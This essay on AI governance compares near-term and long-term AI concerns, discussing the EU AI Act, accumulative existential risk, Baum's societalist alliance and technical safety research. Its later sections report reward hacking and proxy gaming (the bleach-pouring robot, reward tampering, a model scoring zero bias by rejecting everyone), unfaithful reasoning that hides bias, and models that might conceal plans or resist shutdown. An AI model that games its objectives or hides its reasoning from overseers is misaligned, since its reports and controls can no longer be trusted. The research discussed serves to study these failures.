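Even if early choices last, early rules may be bad ones. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

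Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument draws on Collingridge's point about late action, that entrenched technology is hard to change. But his point about early action counts against them. If choices made now will bind people for decades, so will mistakes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can set a system on a course that later regulation struggles to correct. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on the global governance of AI, observes that some early efforts to regulate cyber activities went too far.

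According to research reviewed in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), generative AI spread faster than policy developed, and many of its risks became apparent only after it was in wide use. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators who wait for conclusive evidence may receive it too late to act cheaply or well. It suggests that they act on incomplete information, for instance by tightening a safety standard when early test results reveal a dangerous capability.

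Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of it. One is to predict a technology's effects earlier. The forecasting that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended to people with near-term concerns would help directly with this, because a regulator who knows roughly what is coming is less likely to write rules for the wrong thing.

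The other option is to keep rules flexible. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* proposes that governments treat AI policies as provisional and plan from the start for how they will revise or withdraw them. This would limit the damage from bad rules, but it would also make good rules less durable, because a later government could easily withdraw one after a company complained. People who want to help later generations by regulating AI now may therefore do better to create things that remain useful when the rules change, such as regulators with technical staff and laws that let those staff examine new models.

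### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Union's AI Act illustrates this argument well because work on it began before general-purpose models became widely known and ended after. The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including software for hiring, marking exams and helping the police. Makers of chatbots mostly had to ensure people knew they were dealing with a machine, and most other software faced no new duties.

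*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the draft to an older style of regulation, in which officials estimate how likely and how serious each kind of harm is, rate activities as high, medium or low risk, and direct their inspections accordingly.

The proposal let the Commission add new high-risk uses without passing another law, provided they fell within eight listed areas. This flexibility was a reasonable answer to Collingridge if new dangers came from new uses of software in those areas. But the same general-purpose model can write a poem, sort job applications or help someone break into a computer network, and the company that trained it may never find out how it is used.

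European governments had begun to discuss such systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made the gap much harder to ignore. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers generally have to document these models and give information to companies that build products on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

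The first design made this addition easier in some ways, because lawmakers could add a chapter to a bill already under negotiation, with definitions, penalties and plans for regulators, instead of starting a new law. The preamble to the final Act lists the problem of controlling models that do not follow human intent among possible systemic risks. Almost anyone would call this a long-term concern, and it entered European law through a bill that dealt mostly with near-term ones. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had said in 2019 that policies on present issues could matter in this way.

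The 2021 design was also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because it attached duties to a system's intended use and these models don't have one. Lawmakers kept the old categories and added a test based on capabilities and computing power. The maker of a hiring tool that runs on someone else's general-purpose model now has to comply with the rules for hiring tools while relying on the model's developer for some of the information it needs. The 2021 design made a simpler law harder to write but didn't rule out regulating the models themselves, so it is a case of path dependence without lock-in, as defined above.

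The long negotiation also helped, because it gave lawmakers a chance to change the bill before it took effect. If the EU had passed the 2021 text within a year, it would have needed a new law to cover general-purpose models. But *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study that asked experts about the future of European AI policy, found that most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next decade. One pointed out that the Act took several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early.

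The Act is therefore better evidence that early policy shapes later policy than that it improves long-term outcomes. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are too new for anyone to know whether they will make such models safer. We also can't know what Europe would have done without the 2021 proposal. It might have written a worse law in a hurry after ChatGPT, or a better one designed around general-purpose models from the start.

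### Present harms as part of the catastrophe

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that present decisions about AI affect the choices people will have later. Kasirzadeh draws a more direct connection, arguing that AI's present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe.

In the usual account, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an existential catastrophe in one abrupt event. In the standard example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips takes control of the world's resources and kills the humans who might switch it off. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

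Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for its risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Personalized propaganda and fake evidence have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices give criminals millions of ways into networks. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments are too busy with domestic crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wider wars, and civilization may not recover.

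No system in the story needs to be superintelligent or have a plan of its own, so the story can worry people who think superintelligence is a fantasy as well as people whose main concern is extinction. Kasirzadeh argues that social and existential risks therefore belong in the same field of study. She proposes that separate bodies monitor AI in particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI.

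A story shows how something could happen without showing that it is likely. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

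Jedlička objects that in Kasirzadeh's account the feedback only makes things worse. People in the story suffer one harm after another without organizing effectively against the causes. He thinks real societies would resist, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they demanded limits on AI in 2023. This criticism is fair, although he admits the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance might also add to the disorder. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it.

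Harms accumulate when society has not fully recovered from one before the next arrives. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for partial recoveries, but she does not estimate how fast harms build up or how fast society recovers. She also leaves it to later work to find where the critical thresholds lie, and suggests that researchers use simulations and better monitoring to do so.

Some present harms also matter much more to the hypothesis than others. Her scenario depends mostly on cyberattacks, disinformation and mass unemployment, and she says explicitly that not every social risk has existential implications. A biased sentencing tool might add to people's distrust of the courts, but the blackout across three continents in her scenario would still happen if every court stopped using such tools. People who work on these tools because the tools keep people in prison unfairly would gain a new argument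 for their work, but a rather weak one compared with their original argument.

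## Realigning the factions around AI's effects on society

In 2018, Baum proposed a way for people concerned with near-term AI and people concerned with long-term AI to work together without settling which of them was right. He wanted them to stop arguing over which AI deserves attention and to see a different division in the field, between people who develop AI for its effects on society and people who develop it for its intellectual merit. Someone who wants to fix sentencing software for today's defendants could then work with a futurist, even if they don't care whether the fix still matters in a century.

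### Where each faction comes from

Baum's proposal starts from an account of why people join each side, based on his reading and his dealings with both. He found two kinds of futurist. One kind wants to build a machine that can think as broadly as a person, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), because that has long been a great ambition of the field. These researchers accept that their work may have little practical use for years. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, most of them also believe that creating broad intelligence is a fundamentally different task from creating narrow systems. If they are right, improving image-recognition software will not be enough to produce AGI, so someone has to work on AGI directly.

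The other kind of futurist starts from ethics. If all human lives count equally, including those that have not begun, then future people matter enormously, because there could be far more of them than there are of us. Someone who accepts this cares about anything that could change humanity's course. They care about AI only because it might do so, and they weigh it against other risks such as nuclear war and global warming. Even a small chance that AI will kill everyone is enough to keep them concerned about it.

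Baum admitted that this view can seem harsh. Racial bias in sentencing hurts people now, but it may have little effect on the distant future, so a strict futurist will disregard it. He found it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to fight racial bias and others to ignore it in favor of long-term issues.

Presentists also have mixed motives. Many AI researchers work on current systems because they can test them, and they regard speculation about AGI as bad science. They may not think much about society. Scientists often treat "broader impacts" as less important than "intellectual merit", though the United States National Science Foundation judges grant proposals on both. But other presentists, including Crawford, care a great deal about society. Officials are willing to listen to them because voters and politicians also think mostly about the near term.

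### The new dividing line

Each faction therefore includes some people who care mainly about AI itself and some who care mainly about its effects on society. The examples below illustrate the four combinations.

| | Intellectualist | Societalist |
|---|---|---|
| Presentist | Improves image recognition because the problem is interesting | Measures racial bias in sentencing software |
| Futurist | Tries to build AGI because it is the field's grand dream | Tries to prevent AGI from killing everyone |

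Baum wanted the two societalist groups to work together. Both think AI's effects on society are worth improving, although the futurists start with a kind of effect and ask which technologies could cause it, while the presentists start with a technology and ask what it does to people. He added that societalists can still do intellectually ambitious research. He sided with them because he believed everyone, including AI researchers, has a responsibility to help society. He acknowledged that some people reject this principle, and he did not defend it at length.

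To illustrate reconciliation, he rewrote the passage in which Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction. In his version, the distraction comes from people who only celebrate AI as a scientific triumph. His list of neglected problems still begins with inequality at work, at home and in the courts, followed by the safety of medical products and self-driving cars, the ethics of military AI and, last, "some chance" of an existential threat further in the future.

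The rewriting would require Crawford to drop her complaint about futurists and add their main fear to the list. Futurists would have to accept last place and very cautious wording for a danger that many of them consider the most important. The rewriting also leaves out Crawford's sentence about sexism and racism in algorithms. It keeps the word "inequality", but that is much less specific about what is wrong and who is responsible, so a presentist could fairly object that she had lost her sharpest point.

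Crawford's original named Elon Musk and Bostrom, but the new version names nobody who thinks intellectual achievement is all that matters. Evidence that such people exist comes from surveys of AGI projects by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs. The first, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), identified 45 projects, and most had the stated goal of either benefiting humanity or advancing knowledge. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects, of which 38 had stated humanitarian goals and 26 had stated intellectual ones. No goal could be identified for 18 projects, so at least 10 of the remaining 54 must have had both.

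The surveys partly support the new division. One cluster of academic projects had intellectual goals and did no safety work, while a cluster of companies said they wanted to benefit humanity and did work on safety. But the division leaves out profit. At least 39 of the 72 projects were wholly or partly in private corporations, yet only three listed profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements and suspected that many others wanted profit too. They worried that such companies might put profit ahead of safety and the public interest.

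A company that builds AI to sell it fits neither of Baum's factions well, and it can easily adopt the societalists' language, so a stated concern for society is a poor guide to who will behave well. The surveys provide less evidence about ordinary AI researchers, whose attitudes Baum most wanted to change, because the surveys excluded deep-learning projects that did not explicitly aim at AGI.

### Changing what researchers expect of each other

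The first of the three activities Baum proposed for societalists was to make it normal for AI researchers to try to benefit society. He thought changing a whole community's norms would often work better than persuading its members one at a time. *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2017) lists some ways to do this, such as choosing messengers whom researchers respect and attaching a stigma to AI that does not benefit society. These methods are meant to make developers want to build beneficial AI, whereas laws and payments push them whether they want to or not. In a 2016 working paper on the same subject, Baum argued that what developers want can determine whether the outside pressure works. For example, an engineer who thinks a required safety test is pointless may find a way to pass it without making the product safer.

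Baum recommended starting with near-term issues, and expected the norm to help with long-term ones in three ways:

- It would increase the number of researchers willing to work on AI's effects and reduce the number who resist such work.
- It would last. AGI may be a long-term subject now, but if it gets close, researchers who still hold the norm will turn their attention to it.
- It would encourage researchers to think about ethics, and some of them would come to care about future generations, as many futurists already have.

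The first effect seems likely if researchers who try to do good usually succeed, which Baum says he assumes. The second needs more evidence. He points out that norms against slavery, racism and sexism have endured, and that universities have gradually become more favorable to research across disciplines. But these norms all succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often norms fail. Criminal law also enforces the norm against slavery. Support for interdisciplinary research is a closer comparison because it is a professional norm, but it seldom requires anyone to give up a profitable product.

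A norm could also last but be too narrow. Researchers who learn to check hiring software for bias might still check only for that after AGI arrives. For Baum's plan to work, they have to learn a more general habit of asking how their work will affect people, including in unfamiliar ways.

For the third effect, Baum doesn't estimate how many presentists would come to care about future generations. Ethical reflection might also lead people to put those alive now first instead.

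### Policy that would still be useful later

Baum expected work on near-term policy to better prepare governments for advanced AI. Legal scholars who wrote about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons already had to learn some technical details. Governments that regulate such products would also need staff who understand AI. He recommended fellowships like those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineering association IEEE-USA, along with permanent government jobs.

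Recruiting these people would be difficult. Baum (2016) had noted that computer scientists had less of a tradition of policy work than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers, that many people in the technology business thought less regulation was always better, and that private companies paid very well. In 2018 he hoped that a strong enough norm would persuade some experts to accept a lower salary for the good of society, so his plan for policy depends partly on his plan for norms.

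Some expertise should carry over from one generation of AI to the next. An official who has spent years on self-driving cars knows how to read a test report and how to tell when a company is avoiding a question, but she may not know how to test a system that can deceive its examiners. Baum gave no example of expertise that had already carried over. The EU's AI Act later provided a modest one, when lawmakers who had been working on hiring and policing software turned to general-purpose models. That transfer took a few years and involved technology that was already on sale, so it is weak evidence about preparing for AGI.

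He also suggested that broadly worded rules could remain relevant as AI changes, an idea he credited to the legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*. His example was a rule that developers should "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Laws this broad can last. In another article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses observed that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device.

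The law of murder works because people generally agree on what it means to kill someone, but they don't agree on what is most beneficial to society. Suppose a developer has time either to make a model's decisions easier to explain to rejected job applicants or to make the model easier to shut down. A presentist might choose the first and a futurist the second. The vague wording of Baum's rule keeps it from going out of date, but it also means the rule would not help a regulator decide between them or settle the original dispute.

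Scholars also disagree about whether AI needs new rules at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the common law, which judges develop from case to case, against "bespoke but brittle rules" for each new technology. This supports Baum's preference for breadth. But it also implies that the best legal tools already exist, whereas Baum wrote in 2016 that new uses of AI created a need for dedicated regulations. He also recommended creating institutions to govern AI, which avoids some of these difficulties because their staff can reinterpret a broad rule as the technology changes.

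The remaining activity was technical research on making all AI more beneficial, for which Baum cited work by Dario Amodei and others on preventing unintended harm. In his 2016 column, he compared a military drone that kills civilians as well as its targets with a superintelligence designed to trade stocks that ends up attacking people. Both machines do harm as a side effect of the purpose they were built for.

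### Whether the bargain is equal

Baum advised societalists to emphasize near-term issues when talking to AI researchers, because it is relatively easy to persuade people that these issues matter. Their harms are already visible or soon will be, and people can care about them without believing in a speculative technology.

*The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) had examined the problem of persuasion in more detail. It cited a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25 percent a year, and lives saved 100 years later at 8 percent a year. At those rates, compounded annually, saving one person today is worth about as much as saving 87 people in 20 years, or 2,200 people in a century. Most people with preferences like these will not make sacrifices for someone born in a million years.

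Baum therefore recommended giving people other reasons to act. Some actions that reduce the risk of catastrophe have "co-benefits", such as the money owners save by making a building more energy-efficient. Others fit into work people already do, as when town planners allow for storm surges in their ordinary plans. "The far future does not care why people acted to help it," he wrote. His 2018 paper takes the same approach, although he said in it that he was not arguing for either faction.

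Presentists have some reason to be suspicious of this. In the 2015 scheme, preventing catastrophe is the goal, and everything else an action achieves is a co-benefit. Applied to AI, that scheme makes fairer sentencing a way to get people interested in preventing extinction. The 2018 paper also explains how presentists might become futurists, but not the reverse.

But presentists would soon get what they want: more colleagues, better-informed officials and new rules against the harms they care about. Futurists would have to wait, perhaps for decades, to find out whether any of this helped with AGI. Baum was also open about his strategy. He thought it could be disrespectful to expect people to drop their work because some researcher had concluded that the far future matters more. For measures that serve both sides, the bargain is fair in its results, even though only one side is expected to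 change its mind.

The alliance between presentists and futurists is less secure when their interests diverge. A strict futurist has reason to support work on sentencing only while it is a good way to recruit researchers or build institutions, and may leave if a quicker way to do so appears. Presentists may also leave if futurists ask for a large sacrifice. In 2015 Baum conceded that some sacrifices, such as giving up a promising but dangerous technology, may be justifiable only by their benefits to the far future.

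### What happens when societalists have to choose

Concern for society is a very broad basis for an alliance. A funder that can pay for only one more researcher may have to choose between an expert on biased hiring software and an expert on controlling AGI. Both are societalists, so the label doesn't help the funder choose. The label also excludes few people, since an engineer who builds armed drones may sincerely believe that the drones make society safer.

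Baum expected this objection. He wrote that societalists will always disagree about which effects to focus on, and that this is normal ethical and political debate. Like politicians, they can look for shared interests, trade favors and compromise. He thought the best opportunities would require no sacrifice from either side.

This answer is reasonable when each side can offer something without giving up much. Futurists could publicly support audits of sentencing software, for example, and presentists could support government inspections of companies trying to build AGI. Money is harder to share. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* reports the columnist Christine Emba's criticism that, in practice, longtermism treats preventing existential threats as the most valuable cause for philanthropists. A donor who believes this will consider money spent on sentencing software wasted, and will offer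 little of it in a compromise. A presentist who thinks AGI is a fantasy will feel the same about money for controlling it. The alliance would therefore depend heavily on the experts who, as Baum noted, already think that both near-term and long-term AI deserve attention.

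## Technical problems said to serve both fairness and long-term safety

In his 2018 paper, Baum argued that some technical research helps with both near-term problems, such as biased hiring software, and long-term ones, such as controlling AGI. A funder of such research would not have to choose between experts on the two. Baum called this research "timeless" and gave one example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), a list of open problems from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

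### The claim

The 2016 paper is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a goal in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check the system against it often. Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while it is still learning, or because it learned from poor data. The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. For example, a robot that earns points only for moving a box loses none for knocking over a vase on the way.

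They thought discussing superintelligence was unnecessary and could lead to vague speculation, but they expected the same problems to become more important as AI systems grew more capable and independent. They described their work as useful for risks "both short- and long-term".

Amodei went further in a conversation with Baum, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, saying that an AI more powerful than humans with these problems would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom described. He preferred to study problems he could test on existing systems, and hoped the results would help him understand the later ones. He added that Etzioni, who would publish his survey against Bostrom a few weeks later, had praised the paper.

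This conversation was Baum's main evidence that the research was timeless, and it is weak. Both camps praised the agenda, but nobody had yet shown that a solution to one of its problems for a current system also worked on a much more capable one.

Krakovna wanted more people to work on interpretability and adversarial examples in current systems, but to keep in mind whether their methods would scale to advanced ones. A method can work well today and still be useless later. For example, a safety check that requires an expert to read every line of code a system writes will fail once the system writes more than experts can read.

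How far fairness research overlaps with long-term safety research depends on the problem, and none of these authors quite claimed that the two are the same. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness and transparency as separate topics that were closely related to accidents or overlapped with them.

### Proxy objectives

A proxy objective is a measurable target that designers give a system in place of their real goal, which is hard to measure.

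Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. It can't measure need directly, so it uses software to predict what each patient's treatment will cost next year and enrolls everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. Ann and Beth are equally ill, and full treatment for either of them would cost $10,000 a year. Ann sees a doctor whenever she needs to, so her treatment costs $10,000. Beth has no car and can't easily take time off work, so she gets only 60 percent of the treatment she needs, and her treatment costs $6,000. If nothing changes, the software will correctly predict $10,000 for Ann and $6,000 for Beth, and the hospital will enroll only Ann.

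In this example, predicted cost equals need multiplied by the share of needed treatment that the patient gets. To get the same score as Ann, Beth would have to be two-thirds sicker, with a need of about $16,700 ($10,000 divided by 0.6). So among patients with the same score, those who have trouble getting treatment will be the sickest. Better predictions won't fix this, because the predictions are already right. Deleting race from the records won't fix it either, because the software can predict each patient's cost from their past costs alone.

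In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported this pattern in *Science*, in an algorithm that American health systems were using to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. When the researchers compared patients' scores with their medical records, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill.

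With advanced AI, people worry that the system will actively exploit the proxy. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain to earn the reward. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Real systems have done similar things. In one experiment, a program meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Agents that learn to play video games have also won by exploiting glitches.

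A much more capable agent might tamper with the sensor or computer that records its reward. If a person gives the reward, the agent might get more of it by coercing or hurting that person. Amodei and colleagues add that once an agent has found an easy source of reward, it will tend to keep exploiting it.

The hospital and the robot's designer both measure the wrong thing, but in different ways. Cost was a bad measure of Beth's need even before anyone wrote the software, whereas bleach use was a good measure of cleaning until the designer rewarded the robot for it. This difference affects which remedies work. One of the paper's suggestions is a "trip wire", a weakness that designers deliberately leave in a system so that they can shut the system down if it exploits the weakness. A trip wire wouldn't help Beth, because software that predicts costs doesn't search for weaknesses.

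Amodei and colleagues also suggested combining several measures, which might help in both cases. The hospital could count each patient's diagnosed illnesses as well as costs. But they warned that several measures can fail together, and these two might. Beth sees fewer doctors, so she probably has both fewer diagnoses and lower costs.

A measure of fairness can be a proxy that a system satisfies in the wrong way. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave small language models invented job applications with names that suggested the applicant's race. They scored each model's bias from 0 to 50, based on how often it treated equally qualified applicants differently by race. Gemma 2B, a Google model, scored 8.55. When they added a sentence saying that they did not support affirmative action, its score fell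 to 0 because it rejected everyone. A developer who rewarded only a low score would have had to count this as a perfect result. Nguyen and Tan caught the problem because they also tracked how many applicants the model accepted.

### Unfamiliar data

Machine-learning systems work best on data that resembles their training data. On other data they may give wrong answers with high confidence. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that usually perform well on new data and can detect when they don't.

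In his conversation with Baum, Amodei described two technical failures that were also unfair. Speech recognition trained on quiet-room recordings of Americans without strong accents did terribly on accented speech. Google's photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, which he blamed partly on training photographs that mostly showed white people.

One standard correction is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the people who will use the system. If speakers with accents make up 5 percent of the recordings but 50 percent of the users, the developer gives each of their recordings a weight of 10 (50 divided by 5) and each of the others a weight of about 0.5 (50 divided by 95). This can't work if the training data contains no accented speech. It also assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same in training and in use, which was false for the pneumonia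 software that Crawford and Calo described. Its training records showed how asthma patients fared with intensive care, so reweighting them could not show how those patients would fare at home.

For an advanced system, the most worrying unfamiliar situation may be one in which it could do great damage or resist being switched off. Amodei and colleagues give a milder example, an agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity and overloads the grid. A company whose system does poorly on accented speech can record more speakers, but it can't safely give a system control of a national grid to see how it would behave.

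Software that recognizes unfamiliar inputs could help in both cases. Amodei thought the photo software should have recognized that these pictures were unlike any it had seen and been more careful. That might be enough for the power grid, where the agent could stop and ask an engineer. It isn't enough for fairness, because software that leaves only Black users' photographs unlabeled no longer insults them but still works worse for them.

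Tests can also mislead when they differ from real use. Earlier studies had given language models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, and found that telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this with four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

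Karvonen and Marks then made the task more like real hiring by adding an employer's name, location and text from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they gave yes-or-no answers. The bias consistently favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. It persisted when the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from the careers page of Meta, one of the employers.

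Tests for bias share a problem with long-term safety tests for dangerous behavior in advanced models. Both have to use simplified tasks, and a model that passes may behave differently in real work. Developers had made a special effort to remove race and gender bias, but a few paragraphs about an employer were enough to bring it back. Karvonen and Marks drew a similar lesson about less familiar biases from this result.

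### Reading and editing a model's internals

A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of activations. To find the direction for honesty, for example, they can give the model honest and dishonest statements, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

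Karvonen and Marks used this method to remove the hiring bias that instructions had failed to remove. They worked as follows:

1. They collected a model's activations on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders.
2. They subtracted the average for one group from the average for the other, adjusted for how much each number normally varied, and so got a direction for race and another for gender.
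3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to that midpoint, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

For a single direction, the edit is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white applicants average 6 along the race direction and Black applicants average 2, the midpoint is 4. The edit moves a résumé at 7 down by 3 and a résumé at 1 up by 3, so both end at 4, and the rest of each activation stays the same.

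The edit usually cut the bias to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It worked even when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and indicated race only through membership in a college alumni group, comparing those of the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College with those of Georgetown and Emory. Most of the models lost little general ability. Three of the four lost about 1 point or less on a standard test of knowledge, and the fourth lost 3.7.

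The test covered only two races and two genders, and most of the applications did not include a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks also edited only open models, whose internals anyone can change. An employer that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the developer to make the edit.

Their method came from safety research, where other researchers had developed this kind of edit while studying refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. A tool from safety research therefore helped with a fairness problem, which is the best evidence here for Krakovna's view that interpretability serves both. But both uses involved language models of the same generation, so we learn little about whether the tool would work on a far more capable system.

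Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched for the part of a model's activations that represented race, then replaced each applicant's values there with an average across races. This reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37 to 57 percent. The part they found using university admissions also helped reduce bias in hiring. But the method could fail when they changed the admissions prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright, and it transferred even less well in a small model from Meta.

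Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and deliberately tested their edit on material unlike the scenarios they had used to find the directions. Their better results may be due to larger models, the different method, or editing every layer, and the evidence in the two papers isn't enough to tell which. Gemma 2B favored white applicants over Black ones, whereas the larger models favored Black applicants. Moving everyone to a midpoint works in either case, but a correction that always favored one group would have worsened one of these biases.

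If a change of prompt format can break the method, a change from today's models to a superintelligent one could easily break it too. Karvonen and Marks could test for racial bias by changing the name on a résumé and seeing whether the decision changed. Long-term safety researchers have no equivalent test, because nobody can take a system that may be hiding a plan and switch only the plan on and off. Researchers can train models to deceive and study those, but a more capable system might represent deception differently.

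### Human oversight

People can't check everything an AI system does. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few careful checks with many quick ones, so that the system learns when the quick ones are reliable. A cleaning robot might learn that a floor with no visible dirt usually gets a good report from someone who inspects the office in detail. Hiding the dirt under a rug would pass the quick check but fail the detailed one, which gives the robot a reason not to do it.

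In hiring, a careful check of each decision may still miss bias. Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning that models wrote before deciding and found no mention of race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, selected Black and female applicants for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white and male applicants. Its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender for 63 résumés, but it never acknowledged this in its reasoning. A manager who read every explanation would have found a sensible reason for every rejection. The bias only becomes visible when someone compares many decisions, or changes the name on a résumé and runs it again.

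This result is a warning to safety researchers who hope to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's reasoning. But Karvonen and Marks thought the reasoning might be more revealing on hard tasks, where a model has to work through the steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide first and find reasons afterward. A plan to evade its developers' control would probably take more work, which might make it easier to spot.

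Comparing many decisions is a much better safeguard against unfairness than against catastrophe. An employer that finds a gap between groups after 10,000 applications can correct it and reconsider the people it rejected. But if a single action by an advanced system could do irreversible harm, someone has to stop that action before it happens.

Raji and Dobbe (2024) used two fatal crashes in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* to argue that oversight can fail even when the technical means for it exist. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator meant to supervise it looked at a phone. Uber's managers could review their operators' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the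 sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but investigators concluded that he had relied on it too much and did not understand its limits.

Both crashes bear on long-term safety, though neither was about fairness. Researchers have worked on designing agents that people can interrupt. The Tesla driver could have interrupted his car but didn't, because nothing had prepared him to notice that he needed to.

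### Whether a shared method means a shared problem

Researchers have worked on many problems that matter at more than one level of capability. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, selected from nearly 2,800 search results. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a system works. The least common type included theoretical work on agents that resist correction and the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary engineering safety, and that a sharp division between near-term and long-term problems oversimplifies the field.

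The review provides less evidence about fairness. It searched for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it would probably have missed a paper on biased hiring that used none of them. Searching for "robust" also favors papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that the search ended in November 2023 and left out forums where people concerned about existential risk publish much of their work. A count of topics also can't show that a solution to one problem works on another.

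Raji and Dobbe's paper supports a deeper objection, that two groups can use the same method without having the same problem. Raji and Dobbe, both at the AI Now Institute, compared three of the problems in the 2016 paper with real cases. They pointed out that the 2016 paper's definition of an accident assumes a well-meaning designer whose system departs from the plan. Some harms are planned, or at least acceptable to the planners. Netflix, for example, ran a contest to improve its film recommendations, and a class-action lawsuit followed over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. The customers would have had a complaint even if the recommendations had worked exactly as Netflix intended. Other harms occur before a system does anything, as when companies collect millions of people's faces to train it or pay workers badly to label disturbing images.

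The same objection applies to the hospital example, which assumed that the hospital wanted to help the sickest patients but chose a poor measure. If the managers wanted to save money on expensive patients, cost was the right measure for their purpose and the software worked as intended. Better research on proxies would not help Beth, because she disagrees with the managers about what the software is for. Selbst and colleagues had warned fairness researchers of a related problem in 2019, that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead people or do harm in another.

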